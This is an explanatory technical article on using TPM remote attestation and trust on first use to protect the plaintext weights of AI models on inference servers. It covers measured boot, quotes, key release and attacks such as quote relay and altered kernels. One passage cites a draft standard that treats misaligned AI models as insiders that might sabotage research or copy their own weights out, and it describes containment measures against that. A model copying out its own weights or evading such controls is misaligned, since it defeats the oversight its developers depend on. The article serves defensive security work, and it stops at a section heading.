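# TPM attestation of the code that handles plaintext model weights, and trust on first use

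## Why the code that sees decrypted weights has to be identified

The weights of a neural network are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model, which is far cheaper. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and included an estimate that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word).

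AI developers encrypt weights on disk and on the network. But ordinary hardware can't run an encrypted model, so a program has to decrypt the weights first. From then on, their secrecy depends on what that program does and on what else is running on the same machine.

Remote attestation lets one machine check which software another has loaded before sending it anything valuable. The machine being checked keeps a record of the software it loaded, and a protected component signs that record. On an ordinary server, this component is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which also holds keys and keeps the record. If the owner of the weights ties the decryption key to the record, a server that loaded the wrong software cannot decrypt the weights, but someone still has to decide what the record of the right software looks like.

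### What encryption at rest and in transit leaves open

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that conventional systems encrypt data in storage and on the network but hold it unencrypted in memory while the processor works on it. A neural network layer computes something like *y = f(Wx)*, where *x* is the list of input numbers, *W* is a matrix of weights and *f* is a simple fixed function. The processor needs the actual values in *W* to do the multiplication, so the weights are unencrypted in memory too.

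For now, model weights have to be fully decrypted for inference, which is the running of a trained model to get outputs. Homomorphic encryption schemes can compute on encrypted numbers, but according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, they are not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of inference.

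The weights are also exposed for a long time. A server that runs a model needs them for every token it generates, so they stay in memory as plaintext for as long as the service is up, whereas a server that decrypts a password file needs the plaintext only for a moment. Disk encryption protects the weights if someone steals the drive, but it doesn't protect them from a hostile process on a running machine, because the machine has already decrypted them.

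### The example server

Suppose a server in a data centre has a TPM on its motherboard, one GPU (the processor that does the model's arithmetic) and unencrypted memory. Its disk holds the encrypted weights, and a key service on a different machine holds the key.

When the server powers on, its firmware initialises the hardware and then starts the bootloader, which finds and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel loads the GPU driver, which controls the GPU and moves data to it. Two ordinary programs start last. The weight loader fetches the key and decrypts the weight file, and the inference engine takes in users' text and runs the model on it.

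1. The weight loader reads the encrypted file from the disk. Everything that touches the file up to this point sees only ciphertext.
2. The loader gets the decryption key from the key service. Many systems use two keys here: one encrypts the weights, and a second, which never leaves the key service, encrypts the first. The loader ends up holding the key to the weights either way, and anyone who reads it out of the loader's memory can decrypt a stolen copy of the file at leisure.
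3. The loader decrypts the file into main memory, piece by piece. These are the first plaintext weights on the machine.
4. The GPU driver copies each piece across the internal bus into the GPU's own memory. On a GPU without special protections the pieces cross in the clear.
5. The inference engine directs the GPU to run the model. The weights stay in GPU memory until shutdown, and the engine can copy them back to main memory whenever its code calls for it.

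| Component | Access to plaintext weights | Does its job require it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware | Can read main memory, through the part that stays active after start-up | No |
| Bootloader | None directly, since it has finished by then; a malicious one can start an altered kernel | No |
| Kernel | Can read all of main memory, including the loader's and the engine's | No |
| GPU driver | Can read what it copies, and GPU memory | Only because this GPU cannot decrypt for itself |
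| Weight loader | Holds the key and the plaintext | Yes |
| Inference engine | Can read the weights in GPU memory | Yes |
| GPU and its firmware | Can read everything in GPU memory | Yes |

The Linux kernel can also read the plaintext weights. Hardly any of its tens of millions of lines have anything to do with neural networks, and an administrator can add more code to it while it runs. "Weight-handling code" therefore has to mean everything that *can* read the plaintext, whether or not it needs to. Auditing only the loader and the engine would cover the two programs most likely to handle the weights safely, but miss the layers underneath that can also copy them.

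The bootloader is never present alongside plaintext weights, so strictly it is not weight-handling code. But it chooses the kernel, and a claim about the kernel fails if the bootloader does not behave correctly. The bootloader is therefore part of the claim's trusted computing base, the set of everything that must behave correctly for the claim to hold. Souppaya and others make the same point about hardware in an earlier NIST report, which treats the physical platform as the first layer, on which confidence in the higher layers depends.

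Renting the server makes the list longer. A cloud customer typically gets a virtual machine, and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones) can normally read the memory of each. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which documents the company's own protected mode, states that no one with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network, data centre or support tools should be able to see weights or keys. The example server has no such mode, so several of those people could see them.

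### What a TPM does, and what it leaves undone

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration, normally taken before the machine uses it. The hash is a short value that changes completely if a single byte of the code or configuration changes. The TPM accumulates measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software can add measurements to a PCR but cannot set it to a value of its choosing. On request, the TPM signs the contents of the PCRs in a statement called a quote.

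Servers can check code at start-up in two ways that people often confuse. In *secure boot*, each stage verifies a digital signature on the next stage and refuses to start it if the signature is bad. In *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next one, adds the hash to the TPM's record and starts it regardless. Suppose an attacker replaces the example server's kernel with last year's version, which has a known hole and a valid signature. Secure boot lets it run unless someone has revoked that version. Measured boot also lets it run, but the record now differs from the record of the current kernel, so a remote party can see the difference and withhold the key. Secure boot alone gives a remote party little evidence of what ran. Many servers use both methods.

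Neither automatically covers the weight loader or the inference engine. Those programs start well after boot has finished, so someone has to extend measurement to them.

A TPM records which code was loaded on the server and signs that record, but it does not encrypt the server's memory. Once the key service has released the key, the plaintext weights are in the same readable memory as before, and the TPM does not protect them there. The owner gains evidence about which code was loaded, which is useful only if that code does not leak the weights.

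Memory protection comes from a different technology, the trusted execution environment (TEE), a region that the hardware isolates from the rest of the system. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an encryption engine encrypts data before writing them to memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. A white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic lists three properties of a TEE: the operating system's kernel cannot read its memory, debugging features are off inside it, and it can produce signed proof of the code it is running. A TEE can contain a single program or a whole virtual machine. If it contains a virtual machine, the kernel that cannot read its memory is the host's. The guest's own kernel runs inside the TEE with the weights, which the white paper counts as extra attack surface.

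The same white paper attributes the signed proof to TPM hardware, which blurs the distinction between TPMs and TEEs. Bartock and colleagues describe the TEE's measurements as signed by the TEE's own attestation key, which the processor manufacturer vouches for. A server can have a TPM but no TEE, as in the example, and then it has no memory isolation for its quotes to attest.

The GPU complicates matters because it is a separate device with its own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several designs. If the GPU can attest itself and fetch the key, the host only passes along ciphertext, so the loader, the driver and the kernel can't read the weights. If the GPU can only set up an encrypted channel with the CPU, the weights appear in plaintext in a TEE on each device, and both TEEs need checking. An unprotected GPU can also be attached to a TEE on the CPU, but the weights then cross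 the bus unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede in their white paper that this "is not airtight". Which code can read the weights therefore depends heavily on the hardware, and a claim that holds for one of these designs can be false for another running identical software.

### Who checks the record

Attestation has three roles. The attesting machine produces the evidence. The verifier checks the signature on it and compares the measurements with the expected values. The relying party uses the result to decide, in this case, whether to release a key.

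Bartock and colleagues built a small working demonstration with an encrypted model and sample health data. The attesting machine, a cloud virtual machine protected by TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines, generated a new encryption key pair and included the public key in its attestation request. Intel's attestation service, the verifier, evaluated the evidence and returned a signed token. The virtual machine forwarded the token to a key broker, the relying party, which compared the token's values with its own policy. The broker then requested the decryption key from a separate key management system, which had its own policy, and encrypted its reply so that only the holder of the matching private key could open it. On the example server, one key service both checks the evidence and releases the key, so it is both verifier and relying party.

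The comparison step requires a reference value to compare against. The developer can easily produce one for the weight loader by compiling it and hashing the result. For motherboard firmware, having a reference value depends on whether the vendor publishes hashes and whether there is reason to trust them. If there is no reference value, a verifier can fall back on trust on first use.

Trust on first use means assuming the first key or measurement received is correct and checking later ones against it. A familiar example is SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote machines. On the first connection, the user types "yes" to accept the server's key, usually without checking it, and SSH then warns only if the key changes.

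### What the weight-security documents ask for

RAND sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacker each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. Several of these levels involve identifying code. SL1 mentions TPMs as an example of the hardware root of trust that any modern device with sensitive access should have. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping a read-only, hashed "gold image" of all software relevant to the weights' security as a reference value, and frequently comparing the copies in use against it.

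The demand that matters most here comes at SL4, under confidential computing, the general term for work done inside TEEs. RAND wants three things:

- The TEE withstands physical attack. RAND noted that GPU implementations at the time did not.
- A key generated inside the TEE, and stored nowhere else, encrypts the weights.
- The TEE runs only "prespecified and audited signed code", which decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs the model's response and nothing else.

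Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeat these points fairly closely in their white paper, but they write that RAND "requires" them. RAND's heading includes the words "when available", and RAND describes its levels as benchmarks for calibration, not a standard. The white paper is also not independent of the RAND report. Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, says that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-authored that report.

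The three adjectives in the last item mean different things. A signature shows that someone with the right key approved the code. "Prespecified" is stronger, because it ties the machine to particular programs chosen in advance, which a measurement can check. No measurement can show that code was "audited", because a hash is the same whether or not anyone read the code. Even if the source code was carefully audited, the running binary may differ from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic would address this with reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source and check that they get identical files, or failing that, by analyzing the binary directly. They consider the build machine a very attractive target for attackers. Audited code can also still have flaws. NVIDIA lists vulnerable inference code inside the protected machine, and a compromised key-release administrator, among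 the things its confidential computing does not protect against.

In the usual arrangement, which the example server follows, an outside service holds the key and sends it after receiving a satisfactory quote. RAND's wording rules this out at SL4, because the key must never exist outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise conclude that SL4 effectively means running the key service inside the TEE, which is hard in current systems that give a TEE no permanent storage. They argue convincingly against the more convenient option, a cloud provider's key service. An attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can change the release policy with one edit and decrypt the weights without attacking the attested server.

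At SL5, RAND no longer relies on code identity alone. It asks for devices that hold the weights and cannot output them, with limits enforced in hardware and "not only through the validation of signed code". RAND knew of no existing implementation.

The most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into rules is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft (version 0.1) by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft's central structure is the Weight Enclave, an isolated network in a single building containing every system that needs direct access to the protected weights, whether for training, inference, fine-tuning or research on the model's internals. In confidential computing, by contrast, an enclave is a TEE inside one processor.

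The enclave blocks software by default and runs only vetted code, which must be tested and signed before it goes in. The draft prohibits interactive coding environments altogether. Experiments that AI models write and run take place outside the enclave, in confined machines on the wider network. Thiergart and colleagues also cap the enclave's outbound bandwidth in hardware, at a rate too low to carry the weights out in any useful time. They intend the cap to hold even when the other defences fail.

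The draft's attestation rules are almost entirely about accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). Under control IA-3, on device identity, accelerators must prove their identity and configuration to remote parties with boot measurements signed by hardware-protected keys, in a form that others can check without trusting the host. Under the SI-7 controls, on software integrity, the accelerator must verify its own boot process and store the measurements, accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and check a signature on all code before running it, down to the small programs that carry out single mathematical operations. The draft also warns that a compromised host might chain individually approved operations into a leak. One sentence calls for "continuous attestation verification with tamper-evident logging" but doesn't specify how often the check happens or who performs it.

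For the example server, this covers the last row of the table. The draft defers to existing government frameworks for the boot process of everything else. Its controls mention the TPM once, in reproduced NIST text, as an example of a place to store keys. The draft's own guidance there calls for a secure element, inside the accelerator, that the host cannot reach.

Thiergart and colleagues report that accelerators cannot yet keep the host out of weight handling. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE on the CPU, and they list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. If weights arrived encrypted and only the accelerator could decrypt them, the host's kernel would no longer handle plaintext weights, and its identity would matter much less. Until that is possible, the firmware, bootloader and kernel stay in the trusted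 computing base and have to be attested by other means, which on most servers means the TPM.

The draft also counts misaligned AI models among the threats, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. Version 0.1 contains no mitigations specific to them, but it predicts that the defences against states will overlap substantially with those needed against models. Some do. For example, if only signed code can run next to the weights, a model cannot run its own code there. Attesting the inference engine helps less, because the engine's hash is the same however the model behaves.

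## What a TPM quote proves, step by step

The example server's TPM cannot inspect the server's memory or disk, and it stores only the hashes that other software sends it. In measured boot, each stage sends the TPM a hash of the next stage. Garrett's *What does Remote Attestation buy you?* traces this chain back to a small first block of firmware, which sends the TPM a hash of the rest of the firmware.

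### The extend rule

A PCR that records start-up begins at zero when the server powers on. After that, software can change it only through an operation called *extend*:

`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

Here *H* is a hash function, usually SHA-256, and `||` means writing two values one after the other. Each new value depends on the previous one, so the register holds a fingerprint of the whole sequence.

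SHA-256 values are 64 hexadecimal digits long, so this example uses a simpler toy hash, *H*, in which every value is a two-digit number. *H* joins the old register value and the measurement, in that order, into a four-digit number, squares it, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The bootloader's measurement is 31, the kernel's is 62, and the weight loader's is 74. The measurement of a kernel altered by an attacker is 15.

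| Step | Approved kernel | Altered kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power on | 00 | 00 |
| Extend with the bootloader (31) | H(0031) = 88 | H(0031) = 88 |
| Extend with the kernel (62 or 15) | H(8862) = 61 | H(8815) = 47 |
| Extend with the weight loader (74) | H(6174) = 89 | H(4774) = 53 |

The weight loader is the same in both columns, but the final values differ because they also depend on the kernel's measurement. The order of measurement matters too, so measuring the approved kernel before the bootloader would give 72 instead of 89.

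Once the altered kernel is running, it controls the machine and can send the TPM any measurement. It can't erase the 15, which the bootloader recorded before starting it. It can only try to find a measurement that returns the register to the expected value. This is easy with the toy hash: extending with 18 turns 47 into 61, and the loader's 74 then produces 89, the same final value as an unaltered boot. With SHA-256, finding such a measurement by trial would take around 2^256 attempts.

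A real server spreads its measurements over several registers, but each one works like this.

### From the endorsement key to the policy decision

Before the key service checks any register values, it must verify that they come from a real TPM, since a program imitating a TPM could also report 89. The TPM's manufacturer therefore gives each chip an endorsement key and signs a certificate for the public half. According to *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods*, from the open-source TPM project tpm2-software, the private half should never leave the chip. The key service checks that the certificate leads back to a manufacturer it trusts.

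The certificate identifies the TPM but not the server it is in. *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, says that the TPM 2.0 specification requires someone to establish which machine a TPM belongs to but provides no built-in way to do it. The server manufacturer can issue a platform certificate that ties the two together, or the owner can keep an inventory of which endorsement key belongs to which machine. Garrett describes support for platform certificates as poor. Keylime doesn't verify the machine's identity by default.

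Endorsement keys generally only decrypt, so the TPM needs another key to sign quotes. This attestation key is restricted, which means that the TPM will not use it to sign a forged quote that software hands it. But an attacker could generate a signing key in ordinary software and present it as an attestation key. *Credential activation* rules this out:

1. The server sends the key service its endorsement certificate and the public half of its attestation key.
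2. The key service picks a random secret. It encrypts the secret to the endorsement key, together with the attestation key's name, which is a hash of that key's public part.
3. The server passes the result to its TPM. The TPM decrypts it and returns the secret only if the caller has access to a key with that name inside the same TPM.
4. The server shows the key service that it has the secret, and the key service accepts the attestation key.

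*How To Bind A TPM's Attestation Keys With Its Endorsement Key* (2023), a journal article from the University of Surrey, argues that this problem had not been solved, because each existing way of binding the two keys either fails to bind them or cannot run on a real TPM. It offers a replacement with a security proof and an implementation on real hardware. However, Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025), guidance from the industry body that writes the TPM standard, still describes credential activation as the typical protocol. The guidance does identify a different limitation. Credential activation doesn't let the endorsement key attest to the version of the TPM's own firmware, so a TPM running firmware with a known vulnerability would pass.

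In the proposed fix, the verifier encrypts a temporary authentication key to the endorsement key. The TPM imports that key and uses it to certify the attestation key, and the certification includes the TPM's firmware version. The verifier can then reject bad versions before it trusts the attestation key.

Once the keys are settled, the key service sends a *nonce*, a random number it has never used before, and names the registers it wants. The TPM signs a quote containing that nonce. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that without the nonce, an attacker could save a quote from before the server was corrupted and send it again afterwards.

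A quote contains more than register values. According to the tutorial *What Attestation is*, the TPM signs all of the following:

- a hash of the selected PCRs
- extra data chosen by the caller, which is where the nonce goes
- the TPM's firmware version
- the time on the TPM's clock, and whether that clock might ever have run backwards
- a count of resets, which indirectly reveals reboots, and a count of restarts, which indirectly reveals suspensions

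The key service has to check which registers the TPM signed, because a quote that leaves out the kernel's register can still be valid but provides no evidence about the kernel.

A final value like 89 isn't much use without a record of how the server reached it, so the server also sends an event log listing the individual measurements. Firmware and the operating system write this log, and the TPM never receives it, but the key service can replay it by starting at zero and extending with each entry in turn. If the log lists 31, 62 and 74, the replay gives 89. If the server started the altered kernel and someone edited the log to hide it, the replay still gives 89, but the TPM has signed 53.

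Replaying the log verifies its hashes but not necessarily the descriptions next to them. Garrett notes that a verifier can check an entry's contents against its hash only for some types of event. A label reading "approved kernel" beside an unfamiliar hash is not evidence that the kernel was approved.

In the last step, the key service compares each entry with its reference values and applies a policy to decide whether to release the key. How it gets those values is a separate problem. Some entries may have no reference value. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) gives the example of an unanticipated plug-in storage device and allows the relying party to refuse access for that reason. The key service must also apply the right policy for the machine, because an attacker who can pass one server off as another can choose the laxer policy.

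### How far the formal proofs go

*A Logic of Secure Systems and its Application to Trusted Computing* (Datta, Franklin and colleagues) proves a theorem about almost exactly the chain in the table, with a bootloader, an operating system and one application measured into one register. The adversary can run any program on any machine, read and forge network messages, write to unprotected memory and reset machines, but it can't break cryptography or set a PCR directly.

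The proof shows that if the register holds the measurements of the bootloader, the operating system and the application in that order, the first programs to run after the last reset were that bootloader and then that operating system. It doesn't show that the application ran. Each stage extends the register with the next program's hash and then immediately jumps to that program, so if the register has since received a further measurement, the jump must have happened. No measurement follows the application's, so the machine could have rebooted, or another process could have read the register, before the application started.

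On the example server, the last measurement is of the weight loader. A value of 89 shows that the approved bootloader and kernel ran and that the kernel hashed the approved loader. It doesn't show that the loader started, or that the loader is the program now requesting the key. If another process is requesting it, only the kernel's access rules can stop that process.

The theorem also requires that nothing else can write to the register during start-up. Otherwise a malicious process on another processor core could extend the register with the hash of an approved program and never run it. Datta and colleagues think this assumption usually holds, since booting normally uses a single thread. But they also found an attack that uses *late launch*, a processor security feature that starts a freshly measured program in a protected environment on a machine that is already running. Adding hardware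 support for late launch broke an assumption of the older protocol and let an adversary report false start-up measurements.

Datta and colleagues proved more about late launch, which has its own attestation protocol. In that protocol, the measured program itself extends a special register with the verifier's nonce, does its work, and then extends the register with an end marker. Because the program writes to the register after it starts, the verifier can conclude that the program ran, and that it ran after the nonce was created. The proof covers a program that performs one computation and finishes, but an inference engine may run for months.

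Newer studies use software to search for proofs. *PRA-TLS* (2026) models a protocol for attesting a client application, using Tamarin, a tool that checks a protocol against an attacker who controls the network. Tamarin covers any number of simultaneous sessions and produces an example of an attack if a property fails. The *PRA-TLS* model includes TPM signatures over the evidence and hashes of the application's code. Like the work of Datta and colleagues, it treats cryptography symbolically. Such a proof can rule out a flaw in the order or content of the messages, but it is no evidence that a particular chip keeps its key secret or that a particular bootloader hashes everything it loads.

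### Measuring the loader and the engine

The table applies only if the kernel measures the weight loader. Three common methods extend the chain to programs that start after boot.

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files when programs access them, adds each hash to its own log and extends a PCR. An administrator's policy determines which files it covers. If the inference engine is a Python program, for instance, the kernel executes the Python interpreter, which then reads the engine's code as data. A policy that covers only executables would record the interpreter but not the engine's code.

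IMA is part of the kernel, so its log is trustworthy only if the kernel is. The key service therefore has to check that the boot log shows an approved kernel before it relies on the IMA log. Keylime describes two further limits. The TPM doesn't authenticate whoever sends it a measurement, so any program able to reach it can add events to the end of the IMA log, and the verifier can't tell them from real ones. An attacker can't use this to hide a modified file that IMA has already logged, but an entry for the approved loader doesn't by itself prove that IMA measured the loader. The log also records only what a file contained when a program accessed it, and the file may have changed since.

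With a verified disk image, by contrast, one boot measurement covers the loader, the engine, the Python code and every library on the image. The builder divides the disk into blocks, hashes each one, then hashes the hashes together until a single root value covers the entire image. The root value goes into the kernel's command line. Garrett notes that GRUB, the common Linux bootloader, measures this command line along with the kernel. Whenever the kernel reads a block, it checks the block against the root and rejects it if they don't match. The drawback is that changing one byte of the image requires a new root value and a new reference value.

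The image also can't cover programs that arrive later. Confidential AI, a company that runs software inside TEEs, had this problem with Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across many machines. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the company's attestation reports covered each machine's launch image but not the containers (packaged programs) started afterwards. Two workloads on the same machine had the same attestation even when they ran different code, so a key service relying on attestation alone could have given either one the other's secrets. The company's hardware signs launch measurements through a TEE instead of a TPM, but the same problem occurs on a TPM-equipped server that boots a fixed image and then downloads its inference engine.

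A program can close this gap by extending a PCR itself. On the example server, a small launcher on the verified image could hash the downloaded engine, extend a PCR with the result and then start the engine. The launcher should also hash the command-line arguments, because an option could make an approved engine write its memory to disk. In Confidential AI's design, a workload with the right code but the wrong arguments doesn't get the key.

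All three methods depend on measuring code before it runs. If the engine measured itself after starting, a malicious engine would send the approved engine's hash. The Trusted Computing Group's framework states the general rule that an attesting environment cannot collect claims about itself. The component that measures the code must also run the same bytes it hashed. In the model Datta and colleagues used, each stage reads the next program once, hashes that copy and jumps to it. A launcher that hashes a file and then reads it from disk again gives an attacker a chance to swap the file between the two reads.

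### Two ways to release the key

The model owner can let the TPM control the weight-decryption key. To *seal* a key is to store it under the TPM's protection with a policy that names particular PCR values. The TPM returns the key only while the registers hold those values. If the key is sealed to 89, the TPM returns it after a boot with the approved kernel but not after a boot with the altered one, where the register reads 53. The Trusted Computing Group's framework calls this implicit attestation. Successful use of the key serves as the evidence, so nobody examines a quote. Someone must still decide to install the key, and the framework suggests that a verifier can do this after checking the machine once with an ordinary quote.

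Sealing works without a network connection, and a thief who copies the sealed data can't open it with a different TPM. But it is hard to manage, because every approved update changes the register values, and the owner must reseal the key to the new values or the server can't decrypt its weights. Withdrawing approval is a bigger problem. If researchers find a hole in the approved kernel, an attacker with an old copy of the sealed key can boot the old kernel, reach the register value 89 again and get the weight key without the owner's consent.

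While the register holds 89, any program that the kernel allows to use the TPM can unseal the key, because the TPM can't distinguish that program from the weight loader. Loaders commonly guard against this by extending the register with an arbitrary value as soon as they have the key. This changes the register's value, so no later program can unseal the key until the next reboot.

A remote key broker stores the key off the server and checks each request for it. It can refuse a server running a vulnerable kernel as soon as the owner changes the policy, and it can log every release of the key. But the server can't start without the broker, and whoever controls the broker's policy controls the weights.

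*What Attestation is* describes a protocol in which the broker needs only one exchange. The server sends its two public keys, its quote and its event log. The broker checks the quote and replies with the secrets, encrypted under a session key that it has wrapped by credential activation. When it sends the reply, the broker doesn't yet know that the attestation key is in a TPM, but nobody can open the reply unless the key is in one. The encrypted reply also contains a certificate for the attestation key. The tutorial warns that if the broker also writes this certificate to a public log, an attacker can submit a key made in software alongside someone else's endorsement key and, despite being unable to decrypt the reply, get the fake key's certificate from the log.

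The two forms can be combined. *TPM2_ActivateCredential()*, a reference page on the TPM command that does the decrypting, notes that the sender chooses an authorization policy, which the TPM checks before decrypting. *What Attestation is* shows how the broker can use this policy to require that the PCRs and the reset count still match what the server reported. If the server reboots into an altered kernel after sending its quote, its TPM will no longer decrypt the broker's reply.

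### Relaying another machine's quote

Suppose an attacker runs a malicious kernel on one machine and can exchange messages with the properly configured example server. The malicious machine requests the weight key from the key service and receives a nonce. It forwards the nonce to the example server, receives a quote in return, and sends that quote to the key service as its own. The nonce is fresh, the signature is valid and the registers read 89. If the key service sends the key to whoever sent the quote, the malicious machine gets it.

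A nonce only shows that some TPM signed recently. To stop the relay, the key service has to make its answer usable only by the quoted machine. Credential activation can do this because only the TPM that holds both keys can unwrap the session key, as in the one-exchange protocol. Alternatively, the loader can generate an encryption key pair and put a hash of the public key in the quote's extra data along with the nonce. The key service then encrypts the weight key to that public key. The NIST demonstration by Bartock and colleagues worked this way, with a TEE in place of the TPM.

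Either method still depends on the software on the quoted server. The TPM signs whatever extra data the caller supplies, so a hostile program on the example server could ask for a quote over the *attacker's* public key. A helper program that decrypts credential challenges and returns the result to anyone who asks would be just as bad. The approved kernel has to prevent such programs from using the TPM, and a verifier must examine the kernel and its configuration to judge whether it does.

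Several recent papers and standards drafts deal with the same weakness in TLS, the protocol that protects most web connections. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that a valid TLS identity and valid attestation evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. The IETF draft *EAT Key Attestation* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a machine could present valid evidence about a protected environment while requesting a certificate for a private key kept outside that environment.

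Papers differ on what the evidence should be bound to. *TEE Anchor* (2026) counts a design as robust if the evidence includes data specific to the session, such as the server's certificate, and as weak if it includes only a nonce. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* is stricter and binds attestation to state that exists only for the current connection. It cites earlier work in which attackers who had compromised reusable credentials could relay or substitute evidence in some designs. A certificate lasts for many sessions, so anyone who steals its private key can impersonate the server in all of them. For releasing a weight key, a fresh key pair for each request is safer and adds very little overhead.

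Binding the key to the quoted machine doesn't help if the quoted machine is the wrong one. *TEE Anchor* describes a diversion attack, in which two machines have identical measurements and an attacker silently redirects the connection to the one the client didn't intend. It proposes proving which organization the machine belongs to. On the example server, linking the endorsement key to a known machine serves the same purpose. Without that link, an attacker could buy a server with a genuine TPM, install exactly the approved software, receive the key through the normal process, and then attack the hardware.

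### What follows from a valid quote

If every check succeeds, the key service can conclude that software reported the listed measurements to this TPM, in the listed order, after the TPM's registers last started from zero. It can also conclude that the registers still held the result when the TPM signed the quote, and that the TPM signed it after the key service chose the nonce. Cryptography alone doesn't establish that the example server is running the approved weight-handling code, or that only that server will receive the key. The key service needs ten assumptions to conclude both.

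1. The TPM is genuine, follows its specification and has not leaked its private keys. Physical attacks target this assumption. For a vTPM, it extends to the system that hosts it, and Keylime notes that no certification programme exists for vTPMs.
2. The attestation key is a restricted key inside the TPM that the endorsement certificate identifies.
3. That TPM belongs to the server in question, not to some other machine.
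4. The code that takes the first measurement is accurate. Nothing earlier measures it, and according to the Trusted Computing Group's framework its misbehaviour can't be detected, so a verifier must rely on the manufacturer's word.
5. Each component measured the next one completely, before running it, and then ran the same bytes.
6. No other program wrote misleading measurements to the registers, and nothing reset them outside the expected start-up sequence.
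7. The hash function and the signature scheme are secure.
8. The quote covers every register that matters, and the reference values describe the software that the owner actually means to approve.
9. The server has not rebooted or loaded anything else since the TPM signed.
10. Only the approved program on the quoted server can use the key service's reply.

The ninth assumption becomes less reliable from the moment the quote is signed. Datta and colleagues could prove only that the register held the reported values at some time before the verifier finished. A nonce rules out times before it was issued, but the server can reboot into different software a second after signing. Requesting quotes more often lets the key service notice the change sooner, but the server may already have copied the weights by then.

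Even if all ten hold, several conclusions that a model owner might want do not follow.

The approved code may still have flaws, which a hash can't reveal. *Understanding Attestation* uses separate rules for what the hardware does, how an organization handles its keys, and how a known piece of code behaves. Rules about the code's behaviour, such as how it handles its private keys, need support from analysis and testing.

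The code may have changed in memory. An attacker can use a bug to take over the running engine without modifying a file or starting a new program. IMA then hashes nothing new and doesn't extend the register, so the next quote still reads 89.

The chain of measurements doesn't include the firmware that runs on the GPU. The host's firmware may measure a start-up driver that the GPU supplies, but that driver runs on the host. Someone could therefore replace the GPU's own firmware without changing any register in the example. The GPU needs to produce its own evidence of the firmware it runs, and the key service needs to check that evidence and confirm that it comes from the GPU attached to this server.

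The quote also doesn't show that an administrator can't read the weights. On an ordinary Linux server, an administrator with full privileges can attach a debugger to the weight loader and copy its memory. The debugger may well be on the approved list, since it comes with the operating system, and using it doesn't change the measurements of the kernel or the loader. An owner could approve only an image that has no debugger, allows no one to log in, and has a kernel that blocks access to other programs' memory. The quote would then support the claim that administrators can't read the weights, but only together with an analysis showing that the image does prevent it.

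## How trust on first use works, and what it cannot detect

A valid quote and its event log show that the example server's register reads 89 and that software measured 31, 62 and 74 into it. They don't show whether 62 came from the kernel the owner wanted. A server with the altered kernel produces an equally valid quote, with 53 in the register. The Linux Plumbers Conference slides *rimm and grub2* treat the signature check and the log replay as preconditions for judging a machine, and say that verification alone "doesn't provide much". The verifier also has to recognise the events in the log, so it needs a list of expected values from somewhere.

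### Where the expected values come from

A reference value is more useful the less it depends on the server being examined. This table ranks four sources of reference values from most to least independent.

| Source of the value | What the verifier relies on | When an altered kernel gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducible build | The source code, and several people who compile it separately | The alteration is in the source code, or in a tool that all of them use |
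| Supplier's signed value | The supplier's build machines and signing key | The attacker changed the kernel before the supplier hashed it, or stole the signing key |
| Value captured on a trusted machine | The state of that machine on the day of the capture | The trusted machine has the same alteration |
| First value from the production server | The state of the production server at enrolment | The alteration was already there |

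An owner who uses a supplier's signed value has to trust the supplier, but an attacker who controls only the server can't influence the value. openSUSE's *Remote Attestation with Keylime* describes comparing the hashes in the boot log with a list of good hashes "from a different source". For ordinary files, Keylime's *keylime-policy* tool can build the list from a supplier's package repository instead of the server's own disk, according to ManKier's copy of the tool's manual page.

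Capturing a value on a trusted machine resembles trust on first use. Trzupek's *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a slide deck from the certificate company DigiCert, proposes adding attestation to medical devices already in hospitals and advises, "Capture golden values once, in a known-good state." Someone has to decide that the state is good before the capture, and the measurement doesn't help them decide. Suppose the owner sets up a test server from the same installation image as the production server, and an attacker has already altered that image. Both servers report 53, and the comparison succeeds, because the owner has still trusted a first measurement, this time from the test server. The method does catch an attacker who reached only the production server, and technicians can examine a test server for as long as they like before any weights are at risk.

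Some values also can't be copied from one machine to another. Keylime's *Use Measured Boot* reports that PCR 1 differs between physical machines that boot over the network, because it includes the network card's address. An operator who wants to check PCR 1's final value has to predict it for each machine or take it from the production server.

Only the last row of the table is full trust on first use, and an administrator can end up with it by following ordinary instructions. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* tells the administrator to generate the reference policy on the monitored machine, from that machine's own boot log, and then copy it to the system that manages attestation. Google Cloud's virtual machines start with a somewhat better baseline. According to Google Cloud's *integrity monitoring*, the first baseline comes from "the implicitly trusted boot image",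 but if the customer later updates it, the new one comes from the machine's current configuration.

### Accepting a key and accepting a measurement

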